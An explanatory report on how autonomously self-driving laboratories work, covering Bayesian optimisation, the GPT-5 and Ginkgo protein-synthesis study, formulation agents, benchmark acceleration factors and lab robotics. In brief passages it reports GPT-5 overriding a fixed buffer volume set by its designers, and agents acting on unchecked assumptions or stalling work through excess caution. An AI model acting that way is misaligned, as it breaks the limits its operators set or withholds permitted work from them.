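A more direct test would be to run the same system on the same problems twice, once with a scientist choosing the experiments and once without, and have an independent laboratory check the findings. If the scientist made no difference, the case for keeping a scientist involved would have to rest on the law or on the value of that person understanding the work.

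## How much research self-driving laboratories do on their own

*Toward Self-Driving Laboratory 2.0 for Chemistry and Materials Discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory as a set of instruments that software can control, a program that coordinates them, and an AI method for choosing experiments. Without the AI method, a scientist would have to choose the next experiment after every result.

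### Choosing the next experiment

The usual method in materials research is Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result of each experiment not yet run and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule then uses both to pick one experiment to run.

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction and can change only the temperature. Her best yield so far is 70%, at 80 °C. The model assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, so its predictions are more certain near 80 °C than further away. It predicts a yield of 71% at 82 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and 66% at 100 °C, with a standard deviation of 10. Choosing the highest prediction would mean trying 82 °C, for a likely gain of about 1 percentage point.

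A common rule, called expected improvement, works differently. It calculates how much a new result would beat the best one so far, on average, counting any result that falls short as zero. If the prediction follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the best result so far is b, then

EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. At 82 °C, z is 1 and the expected improvement is about 1.1 points. At 100 °C, z is −0.4 and the expected improvement is about 2.3 points. The rule therefore picks 100 °C. The predicted yield there is lower and the chance of any improvement is only one in three, but the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk.

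If the measured yield at 100 °C is 60%, the model's predictions for nearby temperatures fall and become less uncertain. Expected improvement there drops almost to zero, so the next choice may be 82 °C.

The method works without any chemical knowledge, but people have to decide in advance which quantities can vary, over what range, and which number to maximise. If temperature is the only variable, the search will never include a different catalyst.

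A language model is trained on papers and textbooks, so it can propose sensible experiments before there are any data, suggest an ingredient that nobody listed, and explain its choices in words. But its choices don't necessarily follow from any explicit calculation of uncertainty.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compared the two methods in one small laboratory, which mixed dyes to match a target absorbance spectrum (how much light a liquid absorbs at each wavelength). In each of six campaigns, the system completed 48 cycles of choosing, dispensing and measuring a mixture. The campaigns ran without human intervention for more than 24 hours in total, or about five minutes a cycle. The typical error fell from more than 1 unit of optical density to about 0.01. A language model reached the target in fewer cycles than Bayesian optimisation did. However, the problem was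 easy. The absorbances of mixed dyes roughly add up, so a chemist who had measured each dye could probably have calculated a good recipe.

The two methods can also work together. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) tested four ways of using GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, as an optimisation agent. One test problem was a mathematical function of six variables with many false peaks where a search can easily get stuck. In these tests, giving the agent established Bayesian optimisation software and letting a program run the loop worked better than having the agent write its own optimiser.

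### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

In a much larger test, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, an automated laboratory that people operate remotely through software. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six months of experiments on cell-free protein synthesis.

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells. Researchers break open bacteria and keep the liquid, called lysate, which contains the machinery that makes proteins. They add DNA with instructions for the protein they want, along with salts, amino acids and energy sources. The ingredients interact, so the best recipe is hard to predict. GPT-5's task was to minimise the cost per gram of one test protein, a version of green fluorescent protein. This protein glows, so an instrument can estimate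 from its brightness how much a reaction has made.

GPT-5 designed experiments as plates of 384 small wells, each holding a 20-microlitre reaction. A plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each. The other 72 wells held controls and known amounts of the purified protein, for calibration.

Every design had to pass an automatic check, which Ginkgo's staff wrote with Pydantic, a data-validation library, before the laboratory ran it. The check covered the plate's layout, the controls, the number of repeats, the permitted volumes and the reagents in stock. Because some designs failed, the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as it needed. Two of the 480 plates that passed still had basic flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a mistake in converting nanolitres to microlitres left only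 glucose and ribose in each well, so the wells could not make any protein.

Ginkgo's software, Catalyst, turned the approved designs into instructions for a set of robotic carts. Each cart has one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser, an incubator or a plate reader, and a robot arm that moves plates on and off it. A track carries the plates between carts. The reactions usually ran for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 then received the protein yields, analysed them, wrote a notebook entry with its hypotheses and designed more plates.

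| Step | Plates | Mixtures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | First designs, made without experimental data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | A large improvement in both |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Further improvement in both |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Similar cost per litre, much higher yield |

The totals are not entirely consistent. The plates add up to 480, matching the paper's figure for the six steps, but the mixtures add up to 28,008, while the paper gives 29,527. Elsewhere, Smith and colleagues put the whole project at more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), uses these larger numbers for the six rounds. Neither document explains the difference.

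The mixture to beat was RFopt, which Olsen and colleagues published in August 2025. A litre of the reaction costs $1,676 and produces 2.4 grams of protein, so the cost per gram is

$1,676 ÷ 2.4 = $698.

The cheapest new mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, a reduction of 40%. It produced 3.04 grams per litre, which implies a cost of about $1,283 per litre. The cost per gram fell because each litre of the mixture cost about 23% less and produced 27% more protein.

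### What people did

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as mainly preparing, loading and unloading reagents and other supplies. That is a fair description of running a single plate, but over the whole project people also changed the chemistry, the choice of ingredients and the information that GPT-5 received.

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Before the first plate | Set the goal, wrote the validation check and wrote all the instrument protocols |
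| Throughout | Made lysate, DNA, protein standards and stock solutions; loaded and unloaded the carts; monitored the laboratory remotely |
| During Step 0 | Reformulated stock solutions and tested them by hand |
| After a flawed plate | Tightened the validation check |
| After Step 1 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the new reagents it had suggested, then bought those on sale for use in Steps 2 and 3 |
| After Step 2 | Switched to a different plasmid (the ring of DNA that encodes the protein) and improved the lysate |
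| Before Step 3 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and the preprint describing RFopt |
| After Step 3 | Retested a varied selection of the best mixtures, including by hand in small tubes |
| Before Step 5 | Wrote criteria for grading GPT-5's reasoning, to select which designs to run |
| At the end | Guided GPT-5's summary of what it had learnt and checked its calculations |

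According to the paper's list of contributions, eight people shared the loading, unloading and manual experiments, another group of eight prepared lysate, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. An outside company produced the plasmid in bulk. Some of these people may have spent only a few hours on the project, so the numbers don't measure how much work they did.

Some interventions needed scientific judgement. In Step 0, GPT-5 detected that supposedly identical wells gave very different results, with a standard deviation above 40% of the mean, but it could not fix the problem. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stocks so the dispenser could transfer them more accurately. They also replaced one ingredient that was coming out of solution and made the tyrosine stock more alkaline to keep it dissolved. Afterwards, the variation within a typical plate fell to 17%.

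The need to buy reagents also limited what GPT-5 could discover. It suggested more than 20 reagents to add, and several ended up in the best mixtures. It also suggested enzymes to regenerate expensive ingredients, but the team left out most of these because no supplier sold them, though a scientist who thought one was promising might have made it herself.

OpenAI acknowledges that people had to oversee protocol improvements and reagent handling. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* concludes that the process was not purely autonomous. Still, while a step was running, GPT-5 chose the mixtures and robots tested them in a closed loop. People mostly intervened between steps, and their interventions make the results hard to interpret.

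### How much credit GPT-5 deserves

A control arm would have helped, such as a conventional optimiser or a team of biochemists given the same reagents, lysate, plasmid and number of plates, but Smith and colleagues report none. They used the published yield and cost for RFopt, so the 40% figure is also a comparison between two laboratories with different batches of lysate.

The biggest improvement came in Step 3, just after the team changed the plasmid, the lysate, the software tools, the data and GPT-5's access to the rival preprint. The Decoder points out that this makes the gain hard to attribute. Any one change might have produced most of it, or the changes might have worked only in combination.

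Step 4 used a similar approach to Step 3 and still improved both cost and yield, so it is better evidence that GPT-5 was learning from the results. But luck could have contributed. Step 4 included 4,244 mixtures and Step 3 only 3,211, so even if GPT-5 had picked them all at random from the same range, the best mixture in Step 4 would have had a 57% chance of beating the best in Step 3.

The savings on lysate and DNA probably came more from Ginkgo's protocol than from GPT-5's designs. These two ingredients account for more than 90% of the cost of RFopt, which contains 30% lysate by volume and 8.7 nanomolar DNA. All six of the best new mixtures contain 25% lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA, the standard amounts in Ginkgo's protocol. Machines added both ingredients to the wells in constant volumes while GPT-5 varied the others.

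Ingredients other than lysate and DNA cost $60 per gram of protein in RFopt and $26 in the new work. If the $26 applies to the cheapest new mixture, the cost of lysate and DNA fell from about $1,530 to $1,200 per litre. Had the yield and everything else stayed the same, this saving would have lowered the total cost to about $560 per gram of protein, accounting for roughly half of the overall reduction. But using less lysate would normally produce less protein, so something else must have compensated, possibly GPT-5's recipe, the better lysate or both.

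GPT-5 did work out part of RFopt's recipe independently, by reasoning about which ingredients were expensive and how the reaction might produce them itself. Before it had seen the rival preprint, it suggested potassium phosphate, ribose and nucleoside monophosphates (cheaper forms of RNA's building blocks), all of which were important to RFopt's low cost. The cheapest mixture it found has almost the same ingredients as RFopt in different proportions, with guanine in place of one of the monophosphates. Olsen and colleagues had already reported that this substitution works.

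GPT-5 also proposed explanations for its results. It noted, for example, that reactions with spermidine in Step 5 had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 without it, and suggested that spermidine stabilises nucleic acids and helps ribosomes work. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine, and those mixtures may have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible and say they need further experiments. One useful experiment would be to run each of fifty mixtures with and without spermidine.

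The results also depended on the container. GPT-5 worked mainly with 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. Yields are several times higher in the tubes, probably because more oxygen reaches the reaction.

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFopt | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |
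| Cheapest new mixture | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Most balanced new mixture | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| Highest plate yield among the new mixtures | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |

The mixture behind the headline result had the lowest plate yield of the six new ones that Smith and colleagues list. Plate yield alone would have given GPT-5 little reason to choose it, so the manual tests helped to identify it as well as confirm its performance. The "balanced" mixture may be more useful for automated laboratories, because it costs only $8 more per gram in tubes and produces more than twice as much protein in plates. But its plate result varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The ranking could also change again at larger scales, which would matter to anyone using these recipes for production.

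Other proteins were harder to produce. The team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve of them, and six reached yields high enough to see on a standard gel. A more sensitive test detected nine of the twelve.

The study shows that a language model can run a very large search in a real biological system with few invalid designs, but not how much better the model searched than a simpler method would have. OpenAI and Ginkgo funded the work, and all its authors were current or former employees of the two companies.

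### A comparison on equal budgets

A later study, *Evidence-Grounded Agentic Formulation Development in an Autonomous Laboratory* (Bannigan, 2026), compared search methods directly. It tested Andromeda 2, an AI agent that designs drug formulations and tries them in a miniature automated laboratory. The formulations were oily mixtures containing paclitaxel, a cancer drug. They disperse into fine droplets in the gut, which helps the body absorb drugs that dissolve poorly.

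Andromeda 2 was compared with two alternatives given the same experimental budget. One was Andromeda 1, an older system that uses a probabilistic model to choose experiments, in a way similar to Bayesian optimisation. The other was design of experiments, a standard statistical method in which people plan a set of tests to cover the possibilities systematically.

| | Andromeda 2 | Andromeda 1 | Design of experiments |
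|---|---|---|---|
| Formulations with high performance | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Formulations meeting all four targets | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Median exposure score (mg·min/mL) | 70.1 | 12.0 | 3.5 |

The exposure score is the area under the curve of drug concentration from 10 to 240 minutes, so it is higher when more of the drug stays dissolved for longer. Andromeda 2's median score was nearly six times Andromeda 1's, but their best formulations had similar scores. The agent therefore found many more good formulations, but not a much better one. A company that needs only one formulation would gain less than it might expect from the hit rates. Having twelve would be more useful to a company that expects most candidates to fail later, perhaps because they spoil in storage.

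The agent could also consult the company's structured records of earlier experiments, and Bannigan found that access to them raised the mean exposure score by 34%. *Agentic Systems for Sample-Efficient Drug Formulation Design*, which appears to describe the same system or a closely related one, reports that access to records raised mean drug solubilisation by 45%. In that study, the agent tested 128 formulations in just over a week and matched Bayesian optimisation with a quarter of the experiments. Its second batch was 33% better than its first, without retraining. If Andromeda 1 had less access to the old records, part of the gap between the two systems comes from data rather than better reasoning. The gains from the records also fit Periodic Labs' argument that a laboratory's own data, including its failures, can improve an AI system.

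This is much better evidence about choosing experiments than the GPT-5 study, because the competing methods had equal budgets. It still covers only one drug. Bannigan is also the chief scientific officer of Intrepid Labs, the company behind Andromeda, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Intrepid's work also still involved people, and its scientists monitor the output of every stage, according to a profile in Drug Discovery and Development.

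### Six times fewer experiments than what?

Researchers often summarise comparisons like these with an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the tested method needs. If random search takes 60 experiments to find a good catalyst and Bayesian optimisation takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 acceleration factors from published studies and found a median of 6. The values range from 1.3 to 100 and tend to rise with the number of quantities that the laboratory can vary. Suppose the aim is a result in the top 1% of all possible experiments. A random search needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of finding one, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12, saving about eight weeks if each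 experiment takes a day.

Most of the 33 comparisons use random search or an evenly spaced set of experiments as the reference, but few chemists choose experiments at random. Only two involve a person, and both have a factor of 1.3. One compares the person with random search, so it provides no evidence about learning algorithms. In the other, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature in a simulated synthesis, and Bayesian optimisation took ten.

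People probably do relatively well when there is only one quantity to adjust. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a harder contest, in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser searched ten dimensions for the best conditions for a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists' early lead suggests that adding a language model might help by supplying some of the background knowledge that Bayesian optimisation lacks at the start.

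Most of the values also come from studies that didn't run a second set of physical experiments. Nineteen of the 33 replayed recorded data, and seven used computer models. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for a better way to make palladium films, in which the optimiser needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples. Simulation doesn't seem to explain the high figures in general, since the seven purely physical comparisons have a median of 18. But seven is a small sample, and researchers may be less keen to publish a benchmark when their system does badly. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, of which only about 40% reported any benchmark.

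The acceleration factor can also depend on the choice of target. One laboratory searched for tough 3D structures and compared its optimiser with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The factor is 18 if the target is the best result from the grid, and 56.25 if it is the best result the optimiser reached within a time limit. A large factor doesn't imply a large improvement. For the same kind of structure, the optimiser's best design after a fixed number of experiments was only about 1.2 times as good as the reference method's. Most of the designs were similar, so the optimiser saved a lot of work finding one that was slightly better.

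Starting data can matter even more. In a study of quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals), an optimiser trained on 150 evenly spread experiments beat the best of them after only four new rounds. The reported factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4, which leaves out the experiments used for training. A laboratory without that data would have had to run all 150 experiments as well as the four rounds. It would have ended up with a better material, but saved nothing compared with stopping at 150.

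Running fewer experiments may not save a proportional amount of material. *Accelerating the Development of PLGA In Situ Forming Depots* (2026) tested Andromeda 1 on injectable drugs, using a model trained on earlier results in place of real experiments. Andromeda 1 found a promising formulation after about 35 simulated experiments, while random search took 121, an acceleration factor of about 3.5. It would have used 92 grams of material, about a third less than the 141 grams for random search.

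Lee and colleagues say the pace of discovery depends on how many experiments a laboratory runs in a given time, how much information each one yields, and how efficiently the laboratory turns data into knowledge. The acceleration factor mostly reflects how well a method chooses informative experiments. It leaves out how long each experiment takes, how often the equipment stops and how many hours people spend keeping it running. Suppose a manual project needs 60 experiments at one a day, while a self-driving laboratory needs ten at the same rate but takes 40 days to set up. The acceleration factor is 6, but the project finishes only ten days sooner.

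In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noisy measurements sharply increased the number of experiments an optimiser needed, especially when small changes in conditions had large effects. This makes the work of Ginkgo's staff on the stock solutions look more important, because GPT-5 could hardly have learnt much from small differences between mixtures while results from identical wells differed by 40%.

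An agent's budget can affect how it searches. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chose which reactions on a plate to measure, within limits set by people, including the number of measurements. In tests on recorded data, it typically found the best reaction at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. But in the one campaign with a budget of 28 measurements, it chose to cover everything instead of homing in on the best reaction. This hints that an agent with a generous budget may not try to be quick, though there were only a few runs on a single plate.

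An AI agent can choose experiments better than chance and still fail at a research project. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gave AI agents a fixed budget of experiments in several areas of chemistry and biology and set standards for what counted as a discovery. By the second round, even the agents in the 129 failed trials were picking promising samples 2 to 7.6 times as often as random selection. Yet 95 of these trials missed the discovery standard, which could require both enough good samples and enough variety among them. On a biosensor task, the unsuccessful agents eventually chose as well as the successful ones had at the start, but by then they had too few experiments left. On a propylene task, successful and unsuccessful agents found good samples at similar rates, and 19 of the 24 unsuccessful trials failed only because the agent's final model did not predict new results well enough.

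## Whether laboratory robots can run experiments they were not built for

GPT-5 chose tens of thousands of mixtures at Ginkgo, but the robots put them all through much the same steps, which people had programmed in advance. If GPT-5 had designed an experiment that required a measurement none of the robotic carts could make, someone would have had to buy an instrument, connect it and write code to run it.

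In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call flexibility the bottleneck because a self-driving laboratory runs only the procedures its engineers built into it. A new question can require new hardware, code and calibration, and the specialists who provide them often rely on unwritten know-how. Even moving a machine can make an existing workflow unreliable, because the robot arm still reaches for the old position.

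### Why new instruments need new code

Instruments that do the same job often take different commands. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of centrifuges, some of which are set by speed in revolutions per minute and others by force in multiples of gravity. The force at a given speed depends on the radius of the rotor. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, a rotor with a radius of 10 cm produces about 1,000 times gravity, and one with a radius of 15 cm about 1,500. A script that copies the speed from the first machine to the second will therefore subject the sample to about 50% more force.

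Ordinary instructions can be ambiguous. "Incubate for 24 hours" might mean 24 hours from the command or from when the temperature settles, and one incubator's manual advises waiting at least two hours after the display reaches its target. Language models have also seen few examples of each manufacturer's commands. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent that works in one laboratory can't move to another without retraining, new prompts or custom code, even if the procedure is identical.

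Like King, they propose software that works as a compiler for experiments, and they have tried it in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. Someone still has to connect each new instrument to the software, and the software doesn't make a robot more dexterous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a laboratory can be highly integrated but limited in the physical tasks it can do, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent.

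### A night at A-Lab

A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that makes inorganic powders, runs overnight without people in the room. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes machines that turn powdered ingredients into a slurry, spin it with zirconium beads and bake it in a furnace. An X-ray instrument then scans the product, and for battery materials another instrument measures how easily ions move through it. Each result feeds into the next experiment.

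If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, even at night, and can log in from home, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Some faults presumably have to wait until someone can get to the laboratory.

Many of A-Lab's machines were designed to be operated by hand. Early on, the lab's head, Gerbrand Ceder, and his team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. They also built a shaker from scratch to remove the baked material. According to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023), the staff scientist Yan Zeng and ten students and postdocs spent a little over a year building the laboratory.

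Sisson reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That figure is probably based on the number of samples processed. In 2023, Berkeley Lab said A-Lab could process 100 to 200 samples a day, 50 to 100 times as many as a person, which implies that a person processes about two a day.

Processing 100 times as many samples doesn't mean learning 100 times as fast. Suppose baking and measuring a sample takes a day, and a chemist wants to run ten rounds of experiments, each based on the last. Both she and A-Lab would need ten days. A-Lab might need fewer rounds because it could test far more samples in each one, but hardly 100 times fewer. Ceder himself has said that rapid iteration matters more than working in parallel. The figure also leaves out the year of construction and the student's lost sleep, and it includes samples whether or not the laboratory identified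 them correctly. Outside researchers questioned the identification of its first announced materials.

### How a laboratory could build its own skills

Bai and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, have tried to give the engineering itself to AI agents. Their system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, works in six steps:

1. A person supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory, any known model numbers and access to the instruments' software controls.
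2. An agent identifies each machine and looks for an existing 3D model. If it finds none, it builds one from manuals and pictures, with joints for the doors and drawers. A camera on the robot's wrist then views the room from several angles, and the agent moves the models until they match. The result is a digital twin, a simulated laboratory that accepts the same commands as the real one.
3. The agent compares what the experiment requires with what the laboratory can already do, and lists the missing skills.
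4. It practises those skills in the twin, where it plans grips and paths that avoid collisions.
5. With a person's approval, it tries them on the real robot. Carrying a plate across the room often works straight away, but fitting it into a holder doesn't, because the twin is slightly inaccurate. The robot therefore lowers the plate until it feels contact. If contact comes too early, it shifts the plate sideways until the force drops, then continues down.
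6. It saves the successful actions as a Python script, with sensor checks and recovery steps.

The last step is necessary because having the agent plan every movement was too slow for the chemistry. The script runs alone unless something unexpected happens, in which case the agent returns. A finished skill is therefore ordinary automation, except that a machine wrote the steps.

The hardest skill was loading a plate into a liquid chromatography instrument, which separates a mixture into its components. Its drawer has a spring catch, and the plate fits its holder with only 0.39 mm to spare on each side in one direction and 0.19 mm in the other. The robot first tried to pull the drawer open with magnets, using a fixture that people had attached to the front, but the magnets separated before the drawer was fully open. The agent then tried other approaches in the twin and settled on hooking one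 finger of the gripper behind the front panel. The twin also showed that the gripper would hit the panel if it opened fully to release the plate, so each finger moves only 1 mm. Nobody had programmed this solution, so it is some of the best evidence that the system can deal with unfamiliar equipment.

The system can also make simple hardware. It designed and printed a plastic holder for three vials, which a robot arm then fitted into a stirring device with a nominal clearance of 0.25 mm on each side. This is a step towards flexibility, but the system is still far from being able to build a furnace.

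### One plate of quantum dots

The main test of the whole process was an experiment on cadmium sulfide quantum dots. The system designed a 96-well plate with 48 mixtures, each in two wells. The mixtures combined four amounts of a stabilising acid, three amounts of thiourea (the source of sulfur) and four pH values. The system wrote a liquid-handling program of 236 commands and checked it in a simulator. The laboratory's control software would then reject any change to the reviewed file, a safeguard close to the one Tobias and Wahab wanted for autonomous experiments.

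After the liquid handling, a robot arm took the plate through 19 stages. It moved the plate to a sealer, then to a stand where it could change its grip, and finally into an optical reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured the light from each well.

The brightest well was at pH 10, the highest value on the plate, so an obvious next step would have been to test higher values. But the demonstration covered only one plate, and Bai and colleagues describe it on their website as "one complete experiment". It tested whether the system could set up and carry out an experiment, but not whether it could learn from the result and run a better one.

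The system also learnt to operate RoboChem-Flex, an existing platform for light-driven reactions. Bai and colleagues gave the agent the platform's published description, design files, pictures and basic device commands, but withheld its original control software. The agent built a twin and a model of the 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. After calibration, it predicted when liquid would pass the sensors to within 1.4 seconds in twelve new measurements of journeys lasting 5 to 10 minutes.

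The chemistry that followed is less convincing. Of ten reactions, one failed during preparation, and in another the packet of liquid broke up. Seven entered the main comparison, with product ratios between 0.30 and 0.36. The reaction whose packet broke up used the same settings as the best of the seven but gave a ratio of 0.31 instead of 0.36, a difference nearly as large as the range across all seven. The break-up may explain this, but without clean repeats it is hard to tell which settings are better.

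| Demonstration | What people contributed | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Mixed the stock solutions, filled the source plate, described its layout, approved the plan | One completed run, two wells per mixture |
| Chromatography drawer | Fitted the magnetic fixture, supplied measurements | No success rate |
| Light-driven reactions | Supervised, supplied a needle depth, advised on filling the tubes | No clean repeats |
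| Vial holder | Built the stirring device beforehand | One installation |
| Moving racks of vials between workstations | Set the goal | Simulation only |

People also had to step in while the system was being developed. Agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, or were so cautious about moving that they held up the work. Some got stuck in repeated disagreements until a person settled them. Instruments could fail without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure.

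### How often the robots succeed

A single completed run is weak evidence of reliability, because an unreliable robot could also complete one. If each of the 19 plate-handling stages worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish the sequence in about 14% of attempts. If each stage worked 99% of the time, it would finish in about 83%.

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports more repeats of simpler work. Its robot arm prepares solutions by pouring liquids, and the system checks the results with a balance and a water-quality meter. The language model stays the same, but after each trial the software records what worked and in what conditions, and it looks up relevant records before the next one.

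After 40 practice pours of 20 grams of water, the system's average error was 0.08 grams, compared with 0.13 for a hand-tuned controller. It then adapted its settings to water, sugar solution and olive oil, in amounts from 10 to 40 grams. With the settings fixed, 41 of 43 test pours (95%) came within 0.2 grams of the target. Because the system had already adapted to each liquid and amount, this result doesn't show how accurate it would be on a first attempt.

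LabEvolver also brought a solution to pH 5 with each of three language models, though Wang and colleagues report only one result per model. A version without stored experience succeeded with all three as well. What experience improved was speed, with the average time falling from 25 minutes to 13. The full system then reached all four targets in a harder task that combined pH with electrical conductivity. (The 91.4% success rate that Wang and colleagues also report comes from ALFWorld, a simulated benchmark that has nothing to do with laboratories.)

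LabEvolver builds its plans from 11 types of action. It can reorder these actions to reach a new pH, but if an experiment needed a twelfth type, LabEvolver's designers would probably have to add it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system's reliance on human-designed skills and safety rules may limit it in unfamiliar operations.

*LabVLA* (2026) measures more directly how well a robot performs when conditions change. LabVLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It was trained on 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, with objects placed at random within a 5 cm square. The robot then attempted each task 50 times in each condition.

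| Task | Familiar positions, clear bench | New positions, cluttered bench |
|---|---|---|
| Shake a liquid | 92% | 80% |
| Pour a liquid | 86% | 72% |
| Use a magnetic stirrer | 88% | 74% |
| Insert and remove a funnel | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 86.5% | 74% |

Each average covers 200 attempts, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Two rival models showed similar drops. If failures were independent, a protocol that used all four tasks in a row would succeed about 56% of the time in the familiar conditions and 30% in the new ones. The robot had been trained on these tasks, and only the positions and the clutter were changed.

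Training on the exact task can produce much better results. *VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 98.3% on nine precise chemistry tasks. The robots first learnt from demonstrations, then practised each task for about 46 minutes while people corrected them. At that rate, ten new tasks would take about eight hours of practice. That is much less time than months of engineering, but a person would have to supervise the practice.

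A robot can also be dependable in one setting without being adaptable. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that handled electrodes and a pH probe in experiments on removing dye from water. It completed 15 rounds in about 45 hours without human intervention, so its handling was repeatable in that setting. The evidence that its skills generalise is much more limited, since it consists of the robot picking up an electrode rack from three different positions.

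### A test of general skill

The Toronto system worked with a plate sealer, a chromatography drawer, a flow reactor and a part it had designed itself, and it solved at least one mechanical problem that its developers had not solved for it. But the developers chose the tasks, helped with them and reported few repeats. The high success rates come from robots that had already practised or adapted to the task. None of these groups has shown a high success rate on procedures that were new to the system, so general skill remains unproven.

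To test whether a system can run experiments it was not built for, outsiders could choose 20 procedures after the developers had finished it. The system would run them in a laboratory it had never controlled, with instruments that came only with their manuals. For each procedure, the testers would record whether the first attempt worked, how many hours people spent helping, and how many of 20 further attempts succeeded. An automation engineer would work through the same list for comparison.

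The testers should publish the results for each procedure, because systems with different abilities could have the same average. Across 20 procedures, a system that always succeeds at ten and always fails at the rest averages 50%, as does one that succeeds half the time at each. The first has a fixed repertoire, while the second has a general skill that isn't yet reliable.

Running a second list of 20 equally hard procedures would show whether saved skills make new work easier. If they do, people should spend fewer hours helping with the second list than with the first. Bai and colleagues name a similar measurement as their next step.

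## Whether machines can tell a real discovery from an error

Even when a robot carries out an experiment perfectly, the laboratory can draw the wrong conclusion from it. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Berkeley's A-Lab. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and concluded that it had not made any new compounds.

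### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database that includes calculated stabilities for crystals nobody has made. They kept crystals predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, and left out any that contain rare, toxic or radioactive elements or tend to react with air. From the rest, they chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

To check that the targets were new, they relied on the database's label "theoretical", which means that a compound is missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals. They also searched a handbook and a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. As far as they knew, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

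A-Lab worked on each target in a closed loop. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature, and robots mixed, heated and X-rayed the powders. If the software estimated that the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab stopped. Otherwise, an algorithm worked out which compounds had formed along the way and looked for ingredients that would avoid the ones that kept the target from forming.

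The loop worked well for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes produced two simpler phosphates that would release only 0.008 electronvolts per atom by reacting further. The algorithm then found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, with 0.077 electronvolts per atom still to release, and the target made up 75% of the product. Over the campaign, A-Lab tested 355 recipes and reported success with 41 of the 58 targets, or 71%.

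### How the software read the powders

A-Lab identified its products from their X-ray diffraction patterns in two stages. First, a neural network compared the measured pattern with those of known crystals and of the target. Nobody had measured the target's pattern, so the team simulated it from the calculated structure. To train the network, they simulated 200 versions of each crystal's pattern, with flaws such as strain and impurities. A hundred copies of the network, each with half of some connections switched off at random, voted on what the powder contained.

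The second stage, Rietveld refinement, calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture of crystals would produce. It adjusts quantities such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. At A-Lab, a second AI program chose which quantities to adjust. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained this program to reduce the misfit in as few steps as possible, using eight patterns, all from samples of one compound. When the automatic fit was poor, a person took over.

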